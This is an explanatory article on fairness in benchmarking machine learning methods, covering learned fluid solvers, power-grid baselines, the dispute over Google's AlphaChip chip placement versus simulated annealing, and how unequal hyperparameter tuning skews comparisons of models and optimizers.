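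McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of reporting bias, not proof of it. They blame good intentions as well as incentives, since researchers who want to find uses for machine learning are less interested in reporting where it isn't useful. Among other things, they propose that journals review and accept a study's design before anyone runs the experiments, then publish the results regardless of the outcome.

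### Limits of the review and replies from the field

The review covers only forward problems in fluids, where researchers know the equation and the starting conditions and want to calculate the flow. It excludes inverse problems, such as inferring a material's properties from measurements, as well as solid mechanics and quantum mechanics.

McGreivy and Hakim emailed the researchers whose papers they had rated and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven agreed and suggested improvements, two added information and six disagreed. In response, McGreivy and Hakim changed six ratings and one of the ten replication results.

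Brandstetter, whose own earlier result is in the last row of the table, responded in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024). He still considers learned solvers promising but writes that the field needs stronger benchmark problems to advance.

A group at the Technical University of Munich admitted that the first version of its work on the flow around airfoils lacked a fair comparison, and then lowered the solver's accuracy to make the comparison fairer. The network was still 9.5 times faster than the solver on a CPU, and running it on a GPU made it roughly ten times faster again. This comparison follows the first rule but perhaps not the second, because the solver was OpenFOAM, a general-purpose package that McGreivy and Hakim consider slow.

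Even the first rule depends on how researchers measure accuracy. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) points out that they usually train and test a surrogate on data from the same solver. These data include the solver's numerical errors, so a network can score well by copying them along with the physics. A different numerical method, with different errors, would score worse on this test even if it were equally close to the true flow.

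### Simple baselines for power grids

A study of electricity grids suggests that weak baselines also occur outside fluid simulation. Grid operators must decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the limits of the lines and generators. This problem is called *AC optimal power flow*. Conventional solvers take a while to solve it, and researchers have trained networks to predict the solution directly.

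In *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF*, Dada and Lawrence (2025) tested a leading network, DeepOPF-V, and their own new transformer, OPFormer-V. Both predict the voltage at every node of the grid, which is then used to calculate the generators' output. The simple baselines included linear regression, which predicts each voltage as a weighted sum of the demands, and an even simpler rule that always predicts each node's average voltage in the training data.

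DeepOPF-V was about as accurate as the averages, which ignore the current demand. The transformer beat DeepOPF-V on all three datasets. But on one of them, which had 10,000 cases for a 30-node grid, linear regression beat both networks. Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum, which takes very little time to calculate, so a company could get much the same speedup over the conventional solver without a neural network.

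The data were synthetic, and the largest grid had only 118 nodes. Dada and Lawrence also left out a correction step that DeepOPF-V's inventors apply to its output, although they say its effect is minimal. A rule that ignores its input can do well only if the right answers vary little. These datasets may therefore be too easy to show what a network could add on a harder problem.

### Where learned solvers still win

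Recent studies have applied both rules from the start. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) compared a modified Fourier neural operator with a suitable numerical solver on three problems. The network was faster on all three at low to moderate accuracy, but the numerical solvers did better at high accuracy.

The first problem was the flow of water through porous ground, which multigrid solves very efficiently. At equal accuracy, the network needed far more arithmetic than the solver but was slightly faster on CPUs. It ran about ten times faster on a GPU than on CPUs, but the solver had only one CPU core, so the GPU advantage comes partly from the hardware.

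The network's error did not fall much below 0.5%. Doubling the training set from 4,000 to 8,000 examples reduced it only from 0.56% to 0.49%. Based on the trend Huang and Stuart fitted, a tenfold reduction in error would take about 2,000 times as many examples. The numerical solver can achieve the same reduction with a finer grid, which takes about 66 times as much compute per simulation.

The second problem closely resembled the one on which Li and colleagues had reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times. At equal accuracy, the network was about 10 times faster than a pseudo-spectral solver on both CPUs and GPUs. This is fairly close to the factor of 7 that McGreivy and Hakim had found with different hardware and a different solver. The network is faster because it covers one unit of time in a single calculation, whereas the solver on a 64 × 64 grid takes 128 consecutive steps. The network's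 errors accumulated when it continued from its own predictions for 30 units of time.

The third problem, predicting the air pressure on the surface of a car, suited the network best. OpenFOAM has to calculate the flow in all the air around the car, while the network predicts only the surface pressure. The network's average error was 12.0% to 13.5%, depending on the number of surface points. OpenFOAM reached 12.1% with 22 million cells, which took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores. The match is approximate because Huang and Stuart measured the two errors against different reference simulations and tested OpenFOAM on only six cars. The network also made much larger errors on some cars, including a tall one with strong pressure changes over the hood.

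Comparisons that don't match the methods' accuracy are still common, but some now include the information a reader needs to correct them. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) gives the time per frame for a numerical solver and a learned surrogate on the same GPU. On the two lightest two-dimensional problems, the solver was about 36 times faster. On a demanding three-dimensional flow with 96 cells in each direction, the surrogate was 3 times faster, taking 14.75 milliseconds against the solver's 44.5. But with 64 cells in each direction the solver took only 8.62 milliseconds, so it would be faster than the surrogate if the coarser grid were accurate enough.

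The speedups reported in *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) depend heavily on hardware. When the surrogates ran on a GPU and the reference solvers on a CPU, the surrogates were 734 times faster on a chemical reaction and 186 times faster on a gas flow. When both ran on the same CPU, the surrogates were 72 and 26 times faster. The paper notes that people who run such simulations at scale would normally use faster solvers, such as ones that run on GPUs.

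### Counting data and training

Huang and Stuart deliberately left out the compute used to produce the training data and train the network, which favours the network. In the car example, the reference simulations took 107 minutes each on 256 cores. If each of the 4,000 training cars had needed such a run, the network would have to replace nearly 14,000 of the 31-minute runs to make up for the computing time spent on the data. But the dataset already existed, and other researchers can use it too.

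McGreivy and Hakim recommended that researchers report this break-even point, and Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) worked out how to measure it in *Breakeven complexity*. Their calculation is the same as Afifi's for routing, except that they count time instead of energy and include the time needed to produce the training data. They measure the time saved by comparing the network with the fastest solver setting that is at least as accurate, running both on the same type of GPU.

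On three standard two-dimensional test problems, the networks often had to run hundreds of thousands of simulations before they saved as much time as their data and training had taken, and some never did. On a harder problem, the flow past several obstacles, a few thousand simulations were typically enough. Data and training took up to 64,000 seconds for the standard problems and 420,000 seconds for the obstacles. For illustration, saving 0.2 seconds per simulation would recover 64,000 seconds after 320,000 simulations, and saving 100 seconds per simulation would recover 420,000 seconds after 4,200. A network can therefore be ten times faster than the solver on an easy problem and still not be worth training, because the solver already takes so little time.

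Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they increased the number of dimensions, the length of the simulation or the complexity of the flow. The compute needed by the solver rose much faster than that needed by the network, so the break-even point fell. They consider this a more optimistic view than that of McGreivy and Hakim, whose replications covered mostly easy problems.

However, the networks' errors also grew as the problems became harder, and a low break-even point is of little use if the predictions are too inaccurate for the task. The obstacle result also depends on the particular solver, whose error rose sharply with settings that made it even 10% faster. A numerical method that loses accuracy more gradually on coarse grids would need less compute as a baseline and would raise the break-even point. Zhang and colleagues did not count the compute used for pretraining, on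 the grounds that many users share it.

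## Google's chip placement method against simulated annealing

Most of the disputes so far were about weak baselines, but in chip design each side says that the other gave the rival method too little compute. In 2021, researchers at Google published a learned method for arranging the parts of a chip. Critics inside and outside the company replied that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, does better. Google's researchers answered that the critics had not trained the network properly. The critics then repeated their tests with more hardware, longer training and a pre-trained network from Google.

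### Macro placement and the proxy cost

A large block of a chip can contain a few hundred *macros*, mostly memory arrays, and hundreds of thousands or millions of much smaller *standard cells*, which perform simple logic. *Macro placement* means choosing positions for the macros so that they do not overlap and the cells fit well around them. Other software then places the cells and routes the wires.

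Engineers judge the finished layout by the length of its wires, its power consumption and its timing. One measure of timing adds up how late all the late signals arrive, and this total delay should be as close to zero as possible. Routing a whole block takes too long to repeat for every candidate layout, so both methods in this dispute minimise a quick estimate, the *proxy cost*. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula with the weights that Google's engineers recommended to them:

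proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The program estimates the wire needed for one connection by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around all the points the wire must reach. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), the estimate is (4 − 1) + (6 − 1) = 8. The wirelength term averages this estimate over all connections and divides the average by the block's width plus height. The density term is the average density of the fullest 10% of cells in a grid laid over the block, and the congestion term measures the demand for wiring space in the most crowded 5%.

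In one layout from the later tests, the three terms were 0.102, 0.518 and 0.973. The last two are weighted by half, so the proxy cost was 0.102 + 0.259 + 0.487 ≈ 0.848, and wirelength made up only about 12% of it. A program can therefore lower the proxy cost considerably by spreading components out, even if the wires get longer.

### How the two methods search

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes Google's method, which Google later named AlphaChip. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out choices and adjusts a neural network to make those with good results more likely. The network places one macro at a time on a grid. After the last macro, a simple physical model of attracting and repelling forces positions groups of standard cells, and the program calculates the proxy cost, giving a higher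 reward for a lower cost.

Many copies of the program, called experience collectors, produce trial layouts on CPUs while GPUs use these layouts to train the network. Like the physics-inspired network for graph problems, AlphaChip searches for a solution by training on the block. But it can also start with a network already trained on other blocks, which is called *pre-training*. For the main results in *Nature*, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained the network on 20 blocks for 48 hours. It then took less than six hours for each of five new blocks of Google's TPU chips. They reported layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human designers on all key metrics, and better results than simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic placement program.

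*Simulated annealing* starts with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, it keeps the change with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where T, the "temperature", falls during the run. Suppose a change raises the proxy cost by 0.005. At a temperature of 0.005, the program accepts it 37% of the time, but at 0.0005 only about once in 22,000 times. Early in the run, the search can therefore escape from a poor arrangement by making it temporarily worse, while later it accepts almost nothing but improvements. It needs no training, and it can use extra time to look for a better layout.

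### A stronger annealer

The first criticism came from within Google. Bae, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues wrote *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* in 2022, but the company declined to publish it. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) reports that Bae and colleagues gave the annealer two new kinds of moves and a better starting layout, and equalised the computing time. It reports that the annealer then typically found better layouts than AlphaChip in less time, and that pre-training AlphaChip made little difference.

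Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean reject these results in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They say that an internal committee found the conclusions unsupported, and that they got much better results for AlphaChip with one-line scripts, beating the stronger annealer. The study's 20 TPU blocks are secret, so outsiders cannot check who is right about them. Markov's article does not independently confirm the study, because he co-authored the study and his article contains no new experiments.

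Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego ran the first detailed outside test. They used Google's public code, rebuilt the parts that Google had released only as compiled programs, and wrote their own annealer. They ran 320 copies of the annealer for 12.5 hours and kept the best layout. The main test used three open designs (Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool), each in two manufacturing technologies.

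The annealer had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five. AlphaChip had a smaller total delay in four. On 17 older public circuits, the annealer always had the lower proxy cost, and RePlAce did even better.

### What Google's researchers objected to

Goldie and colleagues replied that this was not the method they had published. The table compares the budgets, including those of the later test.

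| AlphaChip's budget | *Nature*, 2021 | Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | Their updated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 blocks | none | network released by Google |
| Experience collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on each block | under 6 hours | 200 rounds | usually 400 rounds |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or newer | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The 2023 annealer had almost exactly the compute budget that Google had originally given AlphaChip for one block. At the *Nature* paper's exchange rate of 10 CPUs for one GPU, which Cheng and colleagues later adopted, six hours on that paper's hardware equal (16 × 10 + 512) × 6, or about 4,030 CPU-hours. The annealer used 320 × 12.5 = 4,000. In the 2023 comparison, AlphaChip ran on hardware equivalent to 8 × 10 + 26 = 106 CPUs. It ran for longer, and Markov describes the two total budgets as equal,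 but it still had far less hardware than in the original experiment.

Goldie and colleagues objected most strongly to the missing pre-training. They compared it to testing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, without letting it see a game of Go. In the *Nature* paper, a network without pre-training took 48 hours on Ariane to approach the result that a pre-trained network reached in six.

Cheng and colleagues left out pre-training because Google had written in its instructions for Ariane that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper, and because Google had not released a pre-trained network. Goldie and colleagues answered that anyone could pre-train by running the public code on several designs. Both points are reasonable, but the instructions for Ariane do not show that pre-training is unnecessary for larger designs.

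The complaint about stopping early was also well founded. Training curves were available for four of the six cases. In two, the network was still improving when training stopped, and in the other two, training had diverged, meaning the network's errors had jumped instead of settling down.

The last objection to the setup concerned the chips. A technology's size in nanometres roughly indicates its generation, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Wiring problems appear at lower densities in the newest generations, so a proxy cost suited to TPU blocks may need different weights for a 45 nm chip.

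Cheng and colleagues had also found that Cadence's commercial placement software produced shorter wires than AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues considered this comparison unfair because the Cadence version tested came out after their method and might have built on it. They cited their own test from May 2020, which compared AlphaChip with human designers and two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip's layout ranked above the first program's on 13 blocks, below it on 4, and tied on 3. It ranked above the second program's on 15 blocks, below it on 1, and tied on 4.

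If the methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one as uneven as 15 to 1 less than 0.1%. The judges also looked at the final chip metrics, which is better than comparing proxy costs. However, the test did not include simulated annealing. Goldie and colleagues also give no running times or settings for the commercial programs, and licence terms prevent them from publishing a full comparison.

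### The test with a larger budget

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the larger budget in the table. They ran AlphaChip both from scratch and from the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024. If training diverged, they usually restarted it at least twice before giving up.

An improved version of the annealer ran 80 copies instead of 320. Nine times during the run, it replaced the other layouts with the eight best, so every copy continued from one of those. For Ariane, each copy tried about 48 million changes. With a quarter of the processors, the new annealer did about as well as the old one or better, with a proxy cost up to 26% lower.

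Here are the results for seven of the nine cases, with AlphaChip starting from Google's network:

| Design | AlphaChip: proxy cost | AlphaChip: hours | Annealer: proxy cost | Annealer: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 0.970 | 64.0 | 0.878 | 11.2 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 1.108 | 91.4 | 1.175 | 11.9 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 0.695 | 37.2 | 0.692 | 10.2 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 0.825 | 51.1 | 0.683 | 8.9 |
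| MemPool, 12 nm | 0.943 | 89.8 | 0.956 | 10.7 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 0.950 | 36.4 | 0.928 | 10.9 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 0.908 | 58.3 | 0.808 | 9.8 |

The annealer also had the lowest proxy cost for Ariane at 45 nm, so it won six of the nine cases. AlphaChip won the three MemPool cases. At 7 nm, one of AlphaChip's two versions diverged on MemPool, but the other reached a proxy cost of 1.063, compared with 1.139 for the annealer.

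Some of these differences are too small to mean much. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the 7 nm Ariane test with different random seeds, the proxy cost typically varied by about 0.01 for both methods, so the result for Ariane at 12 nm is a tie. The annealer's lead on BlackParrot is much larger than 0.01, and so is AlphaChip's lead on MemPool at 45 and 7 nm.

AlphaChip now had far more compute than the annealer. For BlackParrot at 45 nm, counting each GPU as 10 CPUs, it used (8 × 10 + 256) × 64.0, or about 21,500 CPU-hours, which is 24 times the annealer's 80 × 11.2 = 896. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36, a factor of nearly 60. The compute ratio depends on how many CPUs each GPU counts as, but no plausible number would make the two budgets equal.

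Giving both methods the same compute could therefore only increase the annealer's lead on BlackParrot. AlphaChip won on MemPool, but used about 32 times as much compute as the annealer at 45 nm. Cheng and colleagues did not report how the annealer would have performed with that budget, so these results do not show that AlphaChip is the better search method for large designs.

### What pre-training changed

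The new results support Google's complaint that the 2023 test put AlphaChip at a disadvantage. On BlackParrot and MemPool, starting from Google's pre-trained network cut the proxy cost by 8% to 15% wherever both the pre-trained and from-scratch versions finished. On Ariane at 12 and 7 nm, the reduction was only 1% to 2%. In two cases, AlphaChip beat the annealer only with pre-training. On MemPool at 45 nm, its proxy cost was 1.280 from scratch and 1.108 with pre-training, compared with 1.175 for the annealer. At 12 nm, it was 1.107 from scratch and 0.943 with pre-training, compared with 0.956 for the annealer.

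On the three versions of Ariane, AlphaChip took about as long to find a good layout with pre-training as without it, whereas Google had reported that pre-training saved a lot of time.

Cheng and colleagues also converted Google's 7 nm version of Ariane, the only test design Google has released. AlphaChip's proxy cost (lower is better) was 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training. Both beat the 0.787 Google had published for its best run, which is good evidence that the critics were now running the method correctly. Simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip, with a proxy cost of 0.750.

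They then joined four copies of this design into a block with 532 macros. AlphaChip made no progress in three attempts to train from scratch. When it started from Google's network, it reached 0.707 after 189 hours. The annealer reached 0.693 in 10 hours, and its estimated wire length was 12% shorter.

### A good proxy cost does not guarantee a good chip

Both methods minimise the proxy cost, so it is a fair measure of how well they search, but chip designers care about the finished layout. The next table shows the length of the routed wires, scaled so that AlphaChip's result, again from Google's network, is 100.

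| Design | AlphaChip | Annealer | Cadence | Human designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 100 | 87 | 70 | 78 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 100 | 102 | 91 | 96 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 100 | 89 | 84 | 104 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 100 | 87 | 66 | 71 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 100 | 102 | 86 | 93 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 100 | 87 | 83 | 116 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 100 | 82 | 69 | 73 |

Simulated annealing usually produced shorter wires than AlphaChip, but Cadence's software beat both in every comparison. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, it took 20 minutes on eight processor threads. RePlAce took 19 minutes on one thread, and its wires were 19% shorter than AlphaChip's. Debating whether AlphaChip or annealing deserves more compute can hide a larger difference between these two methods and much faster ones.

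To check whether newer software explained Cadence's lead, Cheng and colleagues ran the 2019 version on Ariane at 7 nm. Its wires were still 13% shorter than AlphaChip's. That version predates Google's first paper on the method, so Cadence building on AlphaChip cannot explain the result. The result still conflicts with Google's blind test, perhaps because TPU blocks suit AlphaChip better or because Google configured the commercial programs differently.

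AlphaChip compared more favourably on timing. Cheng and colleagues report that it had a smaller total delay than the annealer in six of nine cases, although their table supports at most five. On BlackParrot at 12 nm, its total delay was less than a third of Cadence's. These figures vary widely from run to run, and the proxy cost does not measure timing.

The link between proxy cost and the final metrics is generally weak. Cheng and colleagues compared 30 AlphaChip layouts for Ariane, all with proxy costs below 1.0. Across pairs of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires about 70% of the time, but a smaller total delay only about 55% of the time.

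Goldie and colleagues criticised a similar analysis in the 2023 paper for leaving out layouts with high proxy costs. Leaving them out does make the link between proxy cost and chip quality look weaker. But a placement program must choose among good layouts at the end of its search, so the link among those layouts matters most. More compute for either method may therefore lower the proxy cost without improving the chip.

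### Which objections remain

More hardware would probably not have changed AlphaChip's result in this test. It had half as many GPUs and collectors as in the *Nature* paper, but it processed the same number of examples in each training step. Google's follow-up study had recommended the eight-GPU setup for this purpose and found that adding collectors speeds up training without changing the final quality. Cheng and colleagues allowed for the slower training by letting it run longer.

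The complaint that training stopped too early is now much weaker, because training usually ran for twice the recommended number of rounds. Divergence is harder to interpret. With the same machine, design and random seed, one AlphaChip run succeeded and another failed. Google's engineers might know how to prevent such failures, but a user who doesn't must also spend compute on the failed runs.

The annealer did about as well at 7 nm as at 45 nm, which largely answers the objection about old technology. The 7 nm tests are still an imperfect substitute for production chips, because one set uses an academic 7 nm technology and the public data for Google's Ariane lack the timing and layout information needed for a complete test.

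The question of pre-training is only partly settled. Google pre-trained its network on 20 TPU blocks, and a chip company could use its own earlier designs. Cheng and colleagues tried to imitate this with mirrored and shifted versions of the same design, but their network did worse than Google's. On MemPool, pre-training diverged with the most varied sets. Such near-copies are a poor substitute for a range of real blocks, which the critics did not have. According to Markov, Google's follow-up study found that pre-training on earlier versions of the same block improved the results slightly. AlphaChip might therefore be most useful when engineers revise a block many times, but nobody outside Google has tested that properly.

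The new test also does not cover the best current version of AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues now recommend positioning the standard cells with DREAMPlace, which is faster and better than the original force model. Cheng and colleagues deliberately left DREAMPlace out to test the *Nature* paper's claims, not a mixture of reinforcement learning and other techniques already known to work well. That is a sensible way to test the original claims, but an engineer choosing a tool today would want results for the newer version.

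The update weakened one of the critics' arguments. AlphaChip's code groups the standard cells using a rough initial layout from commercial software. In the 2023 paper, starting from a useless layout made the final wires 7% to 10% longer, which suggested that AlphaChip depended on the commercial software. Goldie and colleagues disputed this with their own test. In the update, Cheng and colleagues used newer code, more training and a 7 nm design, and no longer found any benefit from the commercial layout.

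### Does pre-training belong in the budget?

Markov objects that the *Nature* paper's figure of "under six hours" leaves out the 48 hours of pre-training. As with AlphaZero's training, whether this matters depends on the claim. An engineer who already has a pre-trained network can ignore the 48 hours, but anyone claiming that the method needs less compute than annealing must include them.

If pre-training used the same hardware as placement, dividing its time among the five test blocks in the *Nature* paper adds 9.6 hours per block, raising the total for each from six hours to almost 16. Goldie and colleagues list 57 AlphaChip layouts in Google's chips. If a single pre-training run had served all of them, it would have added only about 50 minutes per layout.

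But the updated test does not depend on this calculation, because AlphaChip already used many times as much compute as the annealer to train on each new block, so there was no saving to offset pre-training. This would remain true at Google's original speed, since six hours on the *Nature* paper's hardware equal about 4,030 CPU-hours, or four and a half times what the improved annealer used for BlackParrot at 45 nm. Pre-training can still be worthwhile if it leads to better layouts, because a better chip may be worth far more than a few thousand dollars of computing time. That advantage would have to show up in the final metrics.

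### Google's chips and the missing data

Google has used AlphaChip in its products. Goldie and colleagues report 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the next generation, and 7 in Google's Axion processors. They say that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation, and that the TPU team took a long time to trust it. A company is unlikely to accept poor layouts in chips on which it spends billions, so Google's use of AlphaChip is serious evidence that the method produces good ones.

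The reported comparison is with human designers, so it is weaker evidence that the method beats annealing. Markov also suggests that Google may get good layouts by running AlphaChip many times with different settings and keeping the best, but annealing would benefit from repeated attempts too. The chip company MediaTek has adopted a version of the method, but in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* it describes extending the method "in combination with the industry's best practices", which makes the network's own contribution hard to isolate.

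*Nature* investigated the paper and published an addendum in September 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's conclusion that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The addendum describes the method in more detail and mentions production blocks with more than 500 macros. According to Markov, its new results cover one more secret TPU block, so they do not help outsiders compare the methods at equal budgets.

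Some researchers who still work on reinforcement learning for chips share the concern about speed. *DiversePlace* (2026) describes AlphaChip and its early successors as slow, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) says that AlphaChip learns inefficiently from its trials. Both papers propose improved versions, so the researchers have an interest in pointing out the original's weaknesses. The dispute does not affect other uses of AI in chip design. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026), OpenAI reports that its language models improved circuits in the company's Jalapeño chip.

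Google does not appear to have published a reply to the updated assessment. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results showing AlphaChip's performance but did not get any. Google has not released the TPU blocks behind its main results or the designs used for pre-training. The critics' data were incomplete too. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the exact 45 nm circuit descriptions used in 2023, and the 12 nm technology belongs to a manufacturer that does not allow full publication. Cheng and colleagues have since put their test designs, scripts and annealer online.

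Google could settle much of the argument by running this annealer on its own TPU blocks with the same compute as AlphaChip, then publishing the final wire length, power and timing as percentages of AlphaChip's results. Cheng and colleagues reported their 12 nm results similarly, without revealing the manufacturer's confidential data.

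## New models and optimizers against older ones that were tuned less

Researchers usually train the neural networks they compare on the same kind of chip, so the hardware questions from chess and chip design rarely come up. The compute budgets can still be unequal, because researchers often try many more settings for their own method than for the older one, and results tables seldom show how many they tried for each.

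Training sets a network's weights, but researchers must choose other settings, called *hyperparameters*, before it starts. The most important one is usually the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. Other examples are the number of layers, the batch size (how much data the network sees per step) and the weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Researchers can't calculate the best values in advance, so they run *trials* with different settings and keep the one that scores best on validation data, which are separate from the training data and the final test set.

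### Why more trials raise the best score

The best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, even if the method is no better. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how much higher for random search, in which every trial draws its settings at random. Let V be the score of one trial. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has the probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

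E(best of n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores, and the bracket is the probability that the best of n trials is exactly v. Suppose four trials scored 70, 72, 74 and 80. The average score is 74, and for n = 2 the formula gives (1 × 70 + 3 × 72 + 5 × 74 + 7 × 80) / 16 = 76. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate is biased downward. The formula can count the same trial twice, whereas averaging the higher score from each of the six pairs of different trials gives 76.7.

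The effect is easiest to see if every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then P(V ≤ v) = v, and the expected best of n trials is

n / (n + 1)

If two identical methods produce scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected best score is 50/51, or 0.98, for the one that gets 50 trials and 5/6, or 0.83, for the one that gets 5. The method with 50 trials therefore appears better by 0.15. It would win 91% of such comparisons, because each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best and it ran 50 of them. Another 450 trials would add less than 0.02 to its expected score. Real scores usually lie closer together, which makes the false lead smaller, but the improvements that papers report are often small too.

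Even when two methods get the same number of tuning trials, which one wins can depend on that number. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each for two programs that grade sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale. Logistic regression, which adds up weights for the words in a sentence, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and a convolutional neural network did better with more. The network's best trial reached 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. A paper with 5 trials per method and a paper with 50 would have reached opposite conclusions, each correct for its own budget. Each trial also took 25 times as long for the network (39 seconds on a GPU) as for logistic regression (1.56 seconds on a CPU).

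The same formula can estimate how much tuning went into a published result. Dodge and colleagues applied it to four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, calculating how many random trials each needed to match its published accuracy. The simplest baseline needed 2 and the newly proposed model needed 20. All four improved substantially with more trials. This suggests that the baselines had received too little tuning, although the original researchers may have found their settings by hand. Papers rarely give enough information to check. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

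### Older models after a thorough search

By 2017, several new network designs had overtaken the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned the LSTM and two of its successors with the same automatic program. The successors were the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, which an automatic search had picked from thousands of candidates. The tuning program used earlier results to choose the next settings, and it took about 1,500 trials to find the best ones for one LSTM.

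The usual measure for such models is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is still undecided, so lower is better. These are the results for networks with 24 to 28 million weights on two collections of text:

| Network | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, after tuning | Wikitext-2, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
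| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

All three networks improved, but the LSTM, the oldest, improved by far the most and went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the Recurrent Highway Network had already been tuned more by its inventors, and they call this nearly unavoidable when people develop a model. They could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs, but another team working in parallel reached 57.3 on Penn Treebank with its own LSTM. On a third collection, which the networks processed one letter at a time, the LSTM and the Recurrent Highway Network tied.

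Hyperparameters also mattered more than architecture when the data changed. An LSTM with 10 million weights had a perplexity of 83.2 on Wikitext-2 with the hyperparameters that were best for Penn Treebank, and 69.1 after tuning on Wikitext-2, a larger difference than between any two architectures of that size.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven variants of the generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that trains one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones. Every variant had the same architecture and the same number of trials, fixed in advance at 100 random trials per dataset. The best version of each was then retrained 50 times from different random starting weights. A second test allowed 50 trials from narrower ranges of settings that had worked on one of the datasets. Repeating the experiments would take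 about 6.85 years on a single GPU.

"Are GANs Created Equal?" concluded that most variants of the generative adversarial network (GAN) reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beats the original design. With little tuning, a good variant could lose to a bad one that had a larger budget. Some differences remained under equal budgets, however. The scores use a measure called FID, which is how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. On photographs of faces, the best variant scored 30.0 and the original 55.0, a gap far larger than the variation between repeated runs. One variant, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average than the original on all four datasets, though only barely on one.

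Recommender systems, which suggest films or articles to users, provide a clear case of weak baselines. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 neural methods from four leading conferences and could reproduce the results of seven with reasonable effort. They compared those seven with simple methods, such as recommending what users with similar histories liked, and gave each simple method 35 tuning trials. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to the simple ones. On one dataset, recommending the same most popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method.

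Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran the neural methods with their published settings instead of tuning them again. The inventors had chosen those settings for the same datasets, so the neural methods had probably already received a fair amount of tuning. In two of the seven cases, the published code used the test set to decide when to stop training, which favours the network.

The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%. Its lead over a carefully tuned SLIM, a linear model from 2011, was at most 5%, and on one dataset it had no lead on the measure that both had been tuned to improve. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio et al., 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

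### Optimizers for language models

The same question now arises in training large language models, where more money depends on the answer. An *optimizer* is the rule that turns the errors from each training step into changes to the weights. AdamW has long been the standard choice. It adjusts the step for each weight separately, using running averages of past steps. Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap treat the weights of a layer as a matrix and adjust them together. Optimizers are handwritten rules, not learned methods, but the papers that propose them make the same kind of claim, usually that the new optimizer trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

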